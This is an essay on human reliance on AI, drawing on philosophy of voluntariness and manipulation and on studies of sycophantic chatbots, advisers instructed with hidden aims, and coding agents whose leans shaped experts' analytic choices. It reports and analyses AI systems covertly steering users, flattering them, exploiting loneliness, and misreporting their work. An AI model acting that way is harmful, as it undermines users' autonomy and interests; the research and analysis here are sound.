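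Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and Walter Quattrociocchi later tried to rule out the possibility that people were deferring sensibly. They asked people about visual details in films and provided a model that usually got them wrong, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. With access to the model, admissions of not knowing fell from 44% to 3% of answers, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and average confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Deferring to this model was clearly a bad policy, but it may have seemed sensible to people who were used to AI being right about other things. If so, they made the kind of error that Biswas and colleagues' results would predict.

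### Warranted deference and surrender

Shaw and Nave think surrender can be rational, because following a system with a better record can be the best policy. Deferring without scrutiny on one occasion is therefore not necessarily a mistake. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that people surrender when an AI's output supersedes their judgment instead of supporting it. But if Zagzebski is right, a good authority's belief ought to supersede the judgment of someone who knows less.

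*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) draws a more useful distinction between appropriate delegation and deference that goes beyond a system's demonstrated capabilities. By this standard, the minister's deference is appropriate if her AI has been right about storms, but not if she defers to it because it writes speeches well.

Demonstrated ability isn't enough, because the AI that misleads its user once in a hundred decisions has it too. It also matters whether the person would stop deferring if the AI went wrong. Researchers can measure this by comparing how often people follow correct answers with how often they follow wrong ones. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the difference was only 7.5 percentage points in the control group, so those participants followed the chatbot almost regardless of whether it was right. With payment and feedback, the difference was 34.5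 points, so participants were better at judging when to defer, though they still deferred a great deal.

People need some knowledge of a subject to notice that an answer is wrong, and they may gradually lose that knowledge if they surrender their reasoning to AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to shorter study times on maths problems and less lasting knowledge. The paper's explanation is that generative AI can take over the reasoning, which calculators leave to the student. A student who has let AI reason for her will find it harder to catch its next mistake.

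The minister can't acquire a hydrologist's knowledge during a storm, but she can do most of her checking beforehand. In a quiet month, she could compare the AI's past warnings with what the rivers did, arrange a second, independent source of information, and decide what would make her refuse the AI's advice. She could then follow its recommendation during a storm without asking for reasons, and her deference would be warranted. Without these preparations, she might give the same order, and it might be the right one, but she would probably have given it even if the AI had been wrong.

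## Voluntary reliance and manipulation

The minister may be right to defer to her AI and still have little choice about it, while other people freely choose to rely on an AI that doesn't deserve it. A person can also be manipulated into using an AI even if nobody forced her to use it.

### When reliance is voluntary

In ordinary speech, someone acts voluntarily if she could have done something else. Olsaretti (2004), in *The free market, force and choice*, argues that this isn't enough, and that some choices are non-voluntary even though nobody coerced the chooser. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells Olsaretti's example of two women. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave, since nobody would stop her, but she stays because she knows she would die on the journey, so her staying is non-voluntary. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence that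 no one can cross, so she isn't free to leave. She still stays voluntarily, because she is happy there and would stay anyway.

*Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (Bornschein 2022) discusses a refined version of Olsaretti's test, under which a choice is non-voluntary if a person makes it because she believes her alternatives are unacceptable. The standard of acceptability is objective, and going without food or shelter would clearly fail it.

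Suppose a translator's clients now pay rates that assume she starts from an AI's draft. If she worked unaided, she could not pay her rent, and she has no other way to earn a living. If she uses the AI for that reason, she uses it non-voluntarily. A colleague in the same position likes the AI and would use it even if the old rates came back, so he is more like Wendy. A third translator would lose only her annual bonus if she worked unaided. She may resent the AI as much as the first translator does, but she could manage without the bonus. Colburn thinks an option is unacceptable only if it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to bear the loss it involves, and that it can't become unacceptable merely because another option is much better. So falling behind competitors is not enough to make reliance non-voluntary.

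The test depends partly on what people believe. In another of Colburn's examples, a bank manager opens a safe because she thinks a robber's gun is loaded. The gun is empty, but she still acts non-voluntarily. The same goes for an employee who uses AI only because he wrongly believes he would otherwise lose his job and his home. His employer could make his choice voluntary by telling him the truth.

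De Jasay complains in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* that in Olsaretti's scheme people can be victims of forcing without anyone having forced them. This seems to describe the translator's situation accurately, since her clients and rivals were probably just trying to save money. But it means the test can't determine whether anyone has wronged her.

The minister is harder to classify. She defers because the alternative is to guess, with thousands of lives at risk, but she would be safe herself. Colburn counts only serious harm to the chooser or to people whose well-being she treats as her own. Without this restriction, he argues, a man who saves a drowning baby because he has no acceptable alternative would be acting non-voluntarily. Olsaretti rejects the restriction in her reply (2008), also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*, and allows the moral character of the options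 to matter. The minister probably defers voluntarily on Colburn's version of the test, but perhaps not on Olsaretti's.

### Where reliance comes from

The companion app's user passes either version of the test, because if he doesn't open the app, he has an uneasy but bearable evening. Anyone who thinks something is wrong with his reliance has to look at how it came about.

The minister relies on her AI because she has evidence that it is competent, and would presumably stop if it began to make mistakes. Other people rely on AI out of habit. A man who once asked a chatbot how long to boil an egg may now ask it every time, without ever deciding that it knows better than he does. The translator keeps using AI because of competitive pressure, even if she thinks its drafts are poor, and would stop if the old rates returned. The companion's user depends on his chatbot because a company designed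 it to make him dependent. He might keep using it even if it gave him bad advice, since accuracy isn't the main reason he uses it.

People's reasons for relying on an AI can change. The minister could start with good evidence for relying on hers and, after a few years, consult it out of habit. Competitive pressure can also spread reliance even when nobody has good grounds for it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Who's in Charge?* that teams of people and AIs may outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

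A company can also create dependence without planning to. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which chatbots were 49% more likely than humans to affirm a user's existing point of view. According to *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, participants rated the more flattering responses higher, trusted them more and were more likely to want to keep using the AI. A developer that trained a chatbot to earn high ratings could therefore end up with one that people find hard to give up. Whether that would be manipulation depends on whether manipulation has to be deliberate.

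### Accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to understand what was affecting her. By contrast, people usually know when someone is trying to persuade or coerce them.

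Suppose the company behind the companion has tested hundreds of replies to "goodbye" and found that lonely users stay longest if the chatbot brings up something they told it in confidence. The user sees the reply but doesn't know why he got it. The influence is hidden, and it exploits his loneliness. If the company explained its method clearly each time, he could take it into account, and on this view the company would no longer be manipulating him, even if he stayed just as long.

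Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, thinks this is a mistake because some manipulation is open. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly play on guilt are usually trying to hide it and failing. But Janice's father doesn't seem to be hiding anything, and a chatbot that answered every goodbye with a plea to stay wouldn't seem to be either.

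Robert Noggle's account focuses on the state of mind a manipulator tries to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes his 1996 proposal that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulation is an attempt to make them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. The companion's user may feel that he is abandoning someone when he closes the app. If there is nobody to abandon, his guilt is misplaced, and a company that tries to make him feel guilty is manipulating him, whether or not he can see what it is doing.

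Philosophers disagree about whose ideals matter. In Noggle's 1996 version, the relevant ideals are the manipulator's own. Janice's father sincerely thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty, so by that standard he isn't manipulating her. Similarly, a designer convinced that the chatbot suffered when users left could not manipulate them by making them feel guilty about leaving. Other philosophers avoid this result by using an objective standard, but then someone has to decide how guilty Janice should feel.

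In 2025, Noggle proposed that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty state of mind or an action against one's own better judgment. The account covers a user who has no false beliefs and knows he should call his sister, but gives in when the chatbot pleads with him to stay.

In Klenk's own view, a manipulator doesn't care whether his way of influencing people shows them any reason to do what he wants. Klenk first called this carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* renames it indifference, because "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy, and many manipulators plan with great care.

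Klenk's account is the easiest to apply to a chatbot that a company has trained to prolong conversations. The training rewards whatever keeps the user talking longest, whether that is an interesting question or a guilt-inducing farewell, and regardless of whether the user has a good reason to stay. However, the account may be too broad. A man who wears a good suit to an interview may not care whether it gives anyone a reason to hire him, and few people would call that manipulation.

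The shopper's case is a problem for all of these accounts. She doesn't know that her agent favours machines in the top row, and would struggle to find out. But as far as anyone knows, nobody intended this preference. It doesn't exploit a weakness in her decision-making, because she took no part in choosing the machine. She has no faulty belief or emotion about the other machines, since she never thought about them.

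Suppose instead that a manufacturer secretly pays the agent's developer to favour its products. The bias is now deliberate as well as hidden, but the agent still hasn't changed the shopper's mind. The agent is more like a company's buyer who takes bribes from suppliers. He cheats his employer, but he doesn't need to manipulate her as long as she leaves the buying to him. If the agent then tells the shopper that it compared every machine and found the best one, that looks like manipulation, because it affects whether she will use the agent again.

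### Applying the idea to AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider systems that may manipulate people without their designers intending it. They organise the problem around incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find difficulties with each.

A system has an *incentive* to influence someone in a certain way if doing so would increase its reward in training. Suppose a companion chatbot is rewarded for every minute its user spends talking to it. If its messages can make him lonelier, and loneliness makes him talk for longer, it has an incentive to make him lonely. It might never act on this incentive, for example because the training was too short for it to learn how. A system could also manipulate people without any such incentive, just by imitating the manipulative characters in novels. Carroll and colleagues still expect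 much of the manipulation that AIs learn to come from their incentives, so changing these could prevent it. They also point out that a system has more scope for manipulation if its training rewards long-term results, since a long series of recommendations might make someone addicted even though no single one can.

They use *intent* to mean that people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. One sign of intent would be that the system adapts to keep its influence, for example by meeting each refusal with new arguments. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition without it would count a harmful message that a system tried once at random as manipulation.

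*Covertness* is the extent to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change him. Carroll and colleagues hold that someone who is aware of the influence is being persuaded if he assents to it and coerced if he doesn't. Janice is a counterexample, because she knows what her father is doing and doesn't welcome it, but she isn't coerced, since he leaves her free to go. It is also unclear what a user has to know to count as aware. The companion's user knows that he is talking to an AI, but he may not know how the company trained it or how it makes money.

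To show *harm*, researchers would have to estimate how the user would have changed without the chatbot, then judge whether the difference was bad for him. Comparing him with how he was a year ago isn't enough, because people change all the time. If he is less anxious but sees less of his sister, researchers may disagree about whether he was harmed.

The shopping agent's preference for the top row is very covert and may do some harm, but there is no obvious incentive behind it and no sign of planning. If the agent's developer took payments from a manufacturer and trained the agent to favour that manufacturer's machines, there would also be an incentive, and perhaps intent.

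### Consent to the handover and consent within the task

The shopper decided to delegate the purchase, and the agent then decided which machine to buy. Manipulation could affect either decision.

A company could manipulate the shopper into delegating by inventing satisfied customers, and an AI could do it by undermining her confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's list of common manipulative tactics includes making someone doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on the manipulator's advice. If an AI answered each of the shopper's ideas with a list of trivial things she had overlooked, she might soon give up on her own ideas and let it choose. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates a patient's consent. By the same reasoning, an agent that gained its authority this way would not have the shopper's valid consent to act for her.

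People can also delegate for good reasons and encounter manipulation afterwards. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who wants to protect a forest from developers but has no time to write to the authorities, so she asks an AI to draft a public comment. If the draft misstates her position, through error or manipulation, her comment works against her values even though she still understands the facts and cares about the forest.

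The task may also change the person's own views. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on experiments with more than 2,500 people, in which biased autocomplete suggestions moved participants' opinions on issues such as the death penalty towards the AI's position. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, participants did not notice the influence, and warning them beforehand or explaining it afterwards did not prevent the shift. Accepting help with their writing did not mean they had agreed to let the tool change their minds.

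Consent to the handover doesn't cover either kind of influence. Suppose an elderly man authorizes his niece to sell his house. He accepts that she will choose the estate agent and the asking price, but he hasn't agreed to let her sell the house cheaply to a friend, because he gave her the authority to use on his behalf. He also hasn't agreed to let her talk him into changing his will while they do the paperwork, because he never handed that decision over. A shopping agent that secretly works for a manufacturer is like the niece who sells to her friend, while the biased writing tool is more like the niece who brings up the will.

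Carroll and colleagues accept that people can consent to influence in advance, and give the example of a person who asks a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics. The shopper could likewise accept a free agent that favours its sponsors, but only if she knew about the sponsors. A person under covert influence doesn't know enough to agree to it. People at a magic show consent to deceptions they can't identify, but they know that the purpose is to entertain them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from her, and it would be difficult to consent to that without knowing the objective.

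Manipulation can also affect the choice to rely on an agent without affecting what the agent then does. If a misleading advertisement leads a man to use an agent that serves him faithfully, he has a complaint about the advertisement but not about what the agent buys.

### An experiment with hidden aims

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would notice an adviser with a hidden aim. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in September 2026. The 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. In each of three scenarios they rated four options, talked to an AI for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers designed one option to be best and the other three to be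 harmful in different ways. For example, one fitness tracker was cheap at first but tied the buyer to a subscription.

All the advisers ran on GPT-4o and had a profile of the participant's personality. One had instructions to help the participant without bias. Another had a hidden aim, defined by a score: 100 points if the participant came to prefer a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options, and none for the best option. A third had the same hidden aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

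Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports published results in which advisers with hidden aims made participants' odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times as high. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. The list of tactics did not reliably increase the effect.

Most participants still called these advisers helpful.

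| Adviser | Called helpful, purchases | Called helpful, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

For emotional problems, users rated the adviser with only a hidden aim almost exactly as helpful as the neutral one. A developer would therefore have learned almost nothing about whose interests an AI served by asking users whether it was helpful.

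Some participants did become suspicious. In the 2025 version of the paper, 13.2% of those who discussed purchases with the adviser that had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted. The figure was 28.9% for the adviser that also had the tactics and zero for the neutral adviser. The tactics seem to have made the manipulation easier to spot without making it much more effective. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% of participants mentioned a hidden motive, whichever adviser they had.

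The scenarios were hypothetical and the products had no brand names, so participants had little information besides the AI's advice. People spending their own money might look up reviews. The researchers also told the AIs to pursue these aims, so the experiment doesn't show how often AIs acquire such aims in training. It does show that an AI can do a lot of harm within a task that people willingly bring to it, as people who already trust an assistant do.

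### What happens in ordinary conversations

Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS, looked for similar harm in real use. They had AI models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, so that no one had to read them. They were looking for *situational disempowerment*, which occurs when a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured whether a conversation could cause disempowerment, not whether it did.

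Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

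In most of these conversations, the AI gave users what they asked for. When it distorted reality, it usually did so by enthusiastically agreeing with them, and seldom by inventing facts. Some people asked it whether their partner was manipulative and accepted its verdict. Others asked for messages to send to someone they were dating, sent them word for word, and came back for the next one. The AI had no known hidden aim, so Susser and colleagues' account would probably not count this as manipulation. Klenk's might, if training had made the AI agree with people whether or not they were right.

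Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself. They point out that patients reasonably defer to doctors, and that someone who uses GPS loses nothing important if she forgets how to navigate by the stars. But harm was more common among people who treated the AI as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, depended on it or were in a vulnerable state. They rate discomfort without the AI as a sign of mild dependence, and distress when it is unavailable as a sign of moderate dependence. The companion's user, who feels uneasy when he can't reach his chatbot, would probably fall between the two.

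The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, often because they regretted it. Some said things like "it wasn't me" after sending messages that the AI had written for them. But ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and most of these users went on believing them.

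People who rate conversations are not typical users, and their ratings don't show whether they would have preferred a different answer. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which responses people prefer. Developers can use such a model to train an assistant. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, choosing the responses it scored highest didn't substantially change the share that were disempowering. Training with it may therefore not make the problem much worse, but it can't be relied on to fix it.

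### Whether the user would endorse the reliance

If ratings are a poor guide, a developer could ask whether a person would, on reflection, endorse her reliance on AI. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, uses this test to decide which forms of reliance are acceptable. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can just provide it. The case is different for a student who has said she wants to improve her programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares whether he has other people to turn to.

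The test has the advantage that it allows for differences in what people want. It also gives sensible results in some of the earlier cases. The minister would probably endorse her reliance if she had checked the AI's record on storms. The shopper might be glad to have avoided an afternoon of comparing washing machines, but not if she learned that a manufacturer was paying her agent's developer.

But reliance can change the person who does the reflecting. The user of the companion chatbot might once have been appalled at the idea of taking his problems to a company's product instead of his sister. After a year of using it, he may say that it understands him better than she ever did. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people whether they approve of a change once it has happened, but acknowledge a debate about whether the preferences of earlier and later selves are comparable. Asking can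 also go wrong when people have been misled. The users in Sharma and colleagues' study who kept their false beliefs would presumably have endorsed the conversations that misled them.

We can't always trust the earlier self instead. A man losing his hearing may dread getting a hearing aid and later wonder how he managed without one. His later view is better because he now knows what a hearing aid is like. The companion chatbot's user can also say that his later view is better, because he too knows more than he did a year ago.

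One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the person would still approve after learning how his approval came about. The man with the hearing aid would still approve of it after learning that its makers designed it to be comfortable. If the companion's user learned that the company had chosen the chatbot's farewells to exploit his loneliness, he might feel differently about his evenings with it. If he didn't mind, it would be hard to know whether he had thought it over and accepted it or had become too attached to care. A few weeks without the chatbot might help him judge, but missing it wouldn't prove that anything was wrong, since the other man would miss his hearing aid too.

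It also matters who applies the test. An AI has to guess what its user would endorse, usually from a few conversations, and a company that profits from his reliance benefits if the AI guesses that he would endorse it. The user could reflect for himself, but someone who takes all his difficult decisions to a chatbot may well ask it whether he relies on it too much.

Carroll and colleagues' other suggestion partly avoids this, because it involves asking people in advance what they want. A social media company could ask its users how much time they want to spend on the site next month, and take their answers into account. The companion's maker could ask a new user how often he wants to talk to it and which decisions he would rather discuss with his family. Showing him his answers six months later would at least let him see whether he had changed his mind, which he is entitled to do.

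## Measuring how far the AI shapes delegated work

People can say whether they approve of what they did with an AI, but they can't know what they would have done with a different one. Researchers can find this out for a group by giving some people an AI that leans towards one option and the rest an AI that leans towards the other, then comparing the results.

### A measure that needs no right answer

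If the options are A and B, the influence of the AI's lean is

P(A when the AI leans to A) − P(A when the AI leans to B),

where P(A) is the probability that the user ends up with A. Suppose two hundred bakery owners order websites, and a coin flip decides which of two payment companies each owner's agent prefers. If 95% of the owners whose agents prefer company A end up with A, compared with 10% of the others, the lean has an effect of 85 percentage points. If the figure is 60% in both groups, the lean has no effect.

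The coin flip is essential because agreement alone doesn't show who influenced whom. If an owner who likes company A mentions it, an obliging agent may favour it too, in which case they agree because she influenced the agent.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, built an experiment around this measure. They point out that research on overreliance usually looks at how often people accept wrong advice or override right advice, which requires knowing which advice is right. That approach doesn't work for the bakery owner, because neither payment company is the wrong answer, but the counterfactual measure does. It also needs no theory of persuasion, since it treats an owner who never thought about payments the same as one whose agent persuaded her with a careful comparison of fees.

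For the same reason, it can't be used to distinguish those two owners. It also doesn't show whether the influence did harm or whether the owner would mind. It compares the two leans with each other rather than with a case where the owner has no AI. If nearly every owner would have picked company A unaided, agents that prefer A change almost nothing, and agents that prefer B produce almost all of the effect.

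### Fifty analysts and a farm advice service

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested this on 50 professionals who specialise in causal inference, the use of data to work out what caused what. Their task closely resembled that of the analyst with the training programme. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members, and had to recommend either extending the service to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Participants worked with Claude Code for around an hour.

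Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the choices the analysts faced, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms' productivity levels, with adjustments, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group of farms changed over time. They could assess the service for the whole membership or only for the farms that had enrolled, and they could weight farms equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

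A coin flip decided which side the participant's agent would favour on each of these four choices and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that side. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it was not allowed to falsify data and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four choices of method, participants went with the agent's lean 86% of the time. This gives an effect of 72 points rather than 86, because a lean with no influence would still match people's choices half the time. If participants follow the lean 86% of the time whichever way it points, 86% choose A when the agent leans to A and 14% choose A when it leans to B, a difference of 72 points. The two options needn't be equally popular. If 96% choose A when the agent leans to A, and 76% choose B when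 it leans to B, average agreement is still 86% and the effect is 96 − 24, or 72 points. When the two groups are the same size, the effect is always twice the average agreement minus 100%.

If no analyst ever chose an option just to go against the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions, and analysts would have made the same choice either way on the other 28%. If some analysts did go against the agent, the flip must have swayed others toward the agent's option on more than 72% of decisions to produce the same difference.

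Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four estimates. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large if the lean had no effect.

| What the lean might change | Effect | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| The four choices of method | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
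| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The agent's lean on the recommendation itself had a much smaller effect, which chance could plausibly explain. But the analysts didn't necessarily keep control of the recommendation, because once they had accepted a measure, the agent may have had little left to argue about. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% but yield per unit of cost by only 2%. An analyst who has accepted the first measure will see a result above the board's threshold and probably recommend extending the service, while one who has accepted the second will probably recommend ending it.

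An exploratory analysis, outside the registered plan, supports this explanation. The agents' leans on the four choices of method correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, so knowing the leans added about ten correct predictions out of fifty. Four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes, which leaves only about three analysts per combination, so the exact figure needs to be checked with more people. But it is plausible that the agents influenced the recommendations through the choices of method, which would matter for anyone who reviews only the conclusions of delegated work.

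The analysts had good reasons to work with the agent. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But the fall in errors doesn't justify the agent's leaning toward one option over another, because either option would have been free of error. Not every user can expect such an improvement, either. Among the professionals Ma and colleagues studied, those who delegated more were also more likely to hand in invalid work.

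Experience, self-rated expertise, education and distrust of AI did not reliably protect participants against the lean. With 50 participants, only a large difference between groups such as veterans and newcomers would have shown up clearly. But similar results have appeared in other professions. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used an automated detection tool.

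### How much the result says about ordinary agents

The study's main limitation is that its agent had hidden instructions to argue for one side, which an ordinary agent does not have. Without them, an agent might mention both options or give way sooner. KIberblick lists other limitations. The study used a single task with synthetic data, the participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

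Agents without instructions still favour certain choices, though. When the researchers ran one on the same task, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The coin flips spread the participants' agents evenly over the possible choices, whereas fifty analysts using the ordinary agent would all have had one that favoured nearly the same analysis. 凤凰网 reports the researchers' warning that this could create a false consensus, with many teams appearing to confirm one another's results when they had all followed the same default.

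People have leanings of their own, so the agent may only be replacing one set with another. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a project in which many teams of social scientists analysed whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason their results differed, and affected choices such as how to measure immigration and which countries and years to include. When two AI coding agents were told to hold an anti-immigration view, their results did not detectably shift.

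This contrasts with *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, in which agents tended to report an analysis that suited the belief they had been given. The tasks and instructions differed, so both results may be right. Together they suggest that we can't infer an agent's leanings on technical questions from its apparent opinions. For example, an agent with no opinion about farm subsidies may still choose yield per hectare as its measure every time.

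### Persuaded or going along

The researchers' instructions gave the agents an aim. The agents sent messages, and the analysts were free to refuse. If the messages also changed the analysts' minds, the experiment meets all four of O'Keefe's conditions for persuasion. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along, but some details of the study narrow the possibilities.

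The best evidence of persuasion comes from analysts who had already taken a side. KIberblick reports that they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. Disagreement raised switching by 53 points, so they must have switched only about 7% of the time when the agent agreed. An analyst who had stated a view was evidently paying attention, and something the agent wrote made her give it up. She may have found the agent's argument better than her own, or she may have assumed that it knew more, which would be closer to the minister's deference.

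On 77% of decisions, the agent stated its side before the participant took a position, so such cases made up at most 23% of the total. A participant who starts out favouring A ends with A about 93% of the time if the agent agrees and 40% if it doesn't, so the agent's lean has an effect of 53 points on these decisions. If the participant spoke first on all of the remaining 23%, those decisions would account for roughly 12 of the 72 points (0.23 × 53). The other 60 would come from decisions on which the agent spoke first.

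By the same calculation, analysts followed the lean about 89% of the time when the agent spoke first and about 77% of the time when the analysts did. KIberblick compares the agent's opening move to an anchor, the first number named in a negotiation, which pulls later numbers towards it. It advises people to write down what they favour before they prompt an agent. That may help, but the analysts decided when to speak, and those who spoke first may have cared or known more about the matter at hand, which could also explain the difference.

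On 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely raised any unprompted. The researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent expert might prefer the other. If participants followed the agent's lean on this 39% of decisions as often as on the others where it spoke first, these decisions account for roughly 30 of the 72 points.

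Silence is ambiguous, so these cases do not necessarily all show agreement. One analyst may have read the case for yield per hectare, found it convincing and had nothing to add. Another may have skimmed it and moved on because they had only an hour. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, so they had taken in some of what it wrote. But they may have needed a justification only when asked for one, and used the agent's because it was available.

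Two further experiments could help distinguish persuasion from mere acceptance. In one, the agent would carry out its preferred option without arguing for it. If the effect stayed near 72 points, the arguments had little effect, and the analysts had mostly accepted whatever the agent gave them. In the other, the same analysts would later make the same kinds of choice on new data without an agent. Those it had persuaded should keep their new preference, while those who had only gone along might return to their old habits.

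### What remains after the work is done

Existing research on writing assistants resembles the second experiment because it asks people for their opinions after they finish writing. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, whose suggestions favoured one answer. The suggestions affected both what participants wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

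Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later ran the autocomplete experiments in which warnings failed to prevent a shift in opinions. They also found that the assistant shifted opinions more than a list of similar suggestions that participants could only read. Both groups saw much the same arguments, so the arguments can't explain the whole effect. One possible explanation is that people partly work out what they think from what they write, so someone who accepts half a sentence in favour of a view becomes a little more inclined to hold it.

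If this also happens with reports, going along with an AI's choice may turn into being persuaded by it. An analyst might accept difference-in-differences because the agent had already coded it, spend twenty minutes writing a defence of it, and come to prefer it, even though he hardly considered the choice at first. That preference might not last, however. The surveys came soon after the writing, and the opinions that AIs changed in the political persuasion trials had mostly reverted within months.

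An AI can also affect whether people commit to an answer at all. In the film experiment by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi, with 3,132 participants, "I don't know" almost disappeared from the answers of people who had the unreliable model. If the reported accuracy is also a share of all answers, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. Of those 59 percentage points, 41 match the fall in "I don't know" answers and 18 match the fall in correct answers. So the model mostly supplied answers to people who would otherwise have said they didn't know, much as the agent supplied a view to analysts who had none about weighting.

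### Advice that moved no money

A donation experiment seems at first to show the opposite. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot based on ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest decided alone. Those with an adviser were told whether it was an AI or a human, although more than a third of those with a human adviser suspected it was an AI.

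Participants found the AI advisers much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones. Each gap was at least 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of experiment. The AI advisers also wrote about eight times as many words and justified their recommendations more often. Yet participants pledged £25.80 on average after talking to an AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and chance could explain these differences. The experiment doesn't rule out a moderate effect, since the data are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by up to £10 compared with no advice.

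But this experiment randomised only who gave the advice, not what the adviser favoured. When advisers named an amount, the AIs suggested £36.70 on average and the people suggested £35.90. Even if every participant had followed such advice exactly, the two groups would have given nearly the same amount. The result therefore provides little evidence of how far an AI with a strong preference could have moved them.

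With no participant to advise, the model leaned towards charity, giving it all £97 in 20 out of 20 attempts when asked directly how to split the money. In conversation it accommodated the participant, and 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the participant was doing, compared with 47% of the human advisers. The influence ran in the opposite direction from the analysts' case, although the 87% is close to the analysts' 86%. The donors' advisers went along with the donors, whereas the analysts' agents had leans that were set by a coin flip and so couldn't have come from the analysts.

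Ordinary assistants probably accommodate users' preferences to some extent and follow their own habits to some extent. The AI may agree with a user who states a preference, in which case an experiment that fixes the AI's lean in advance will overstate its influence on users like her. When a user states no preference, the AI follows its own habits.

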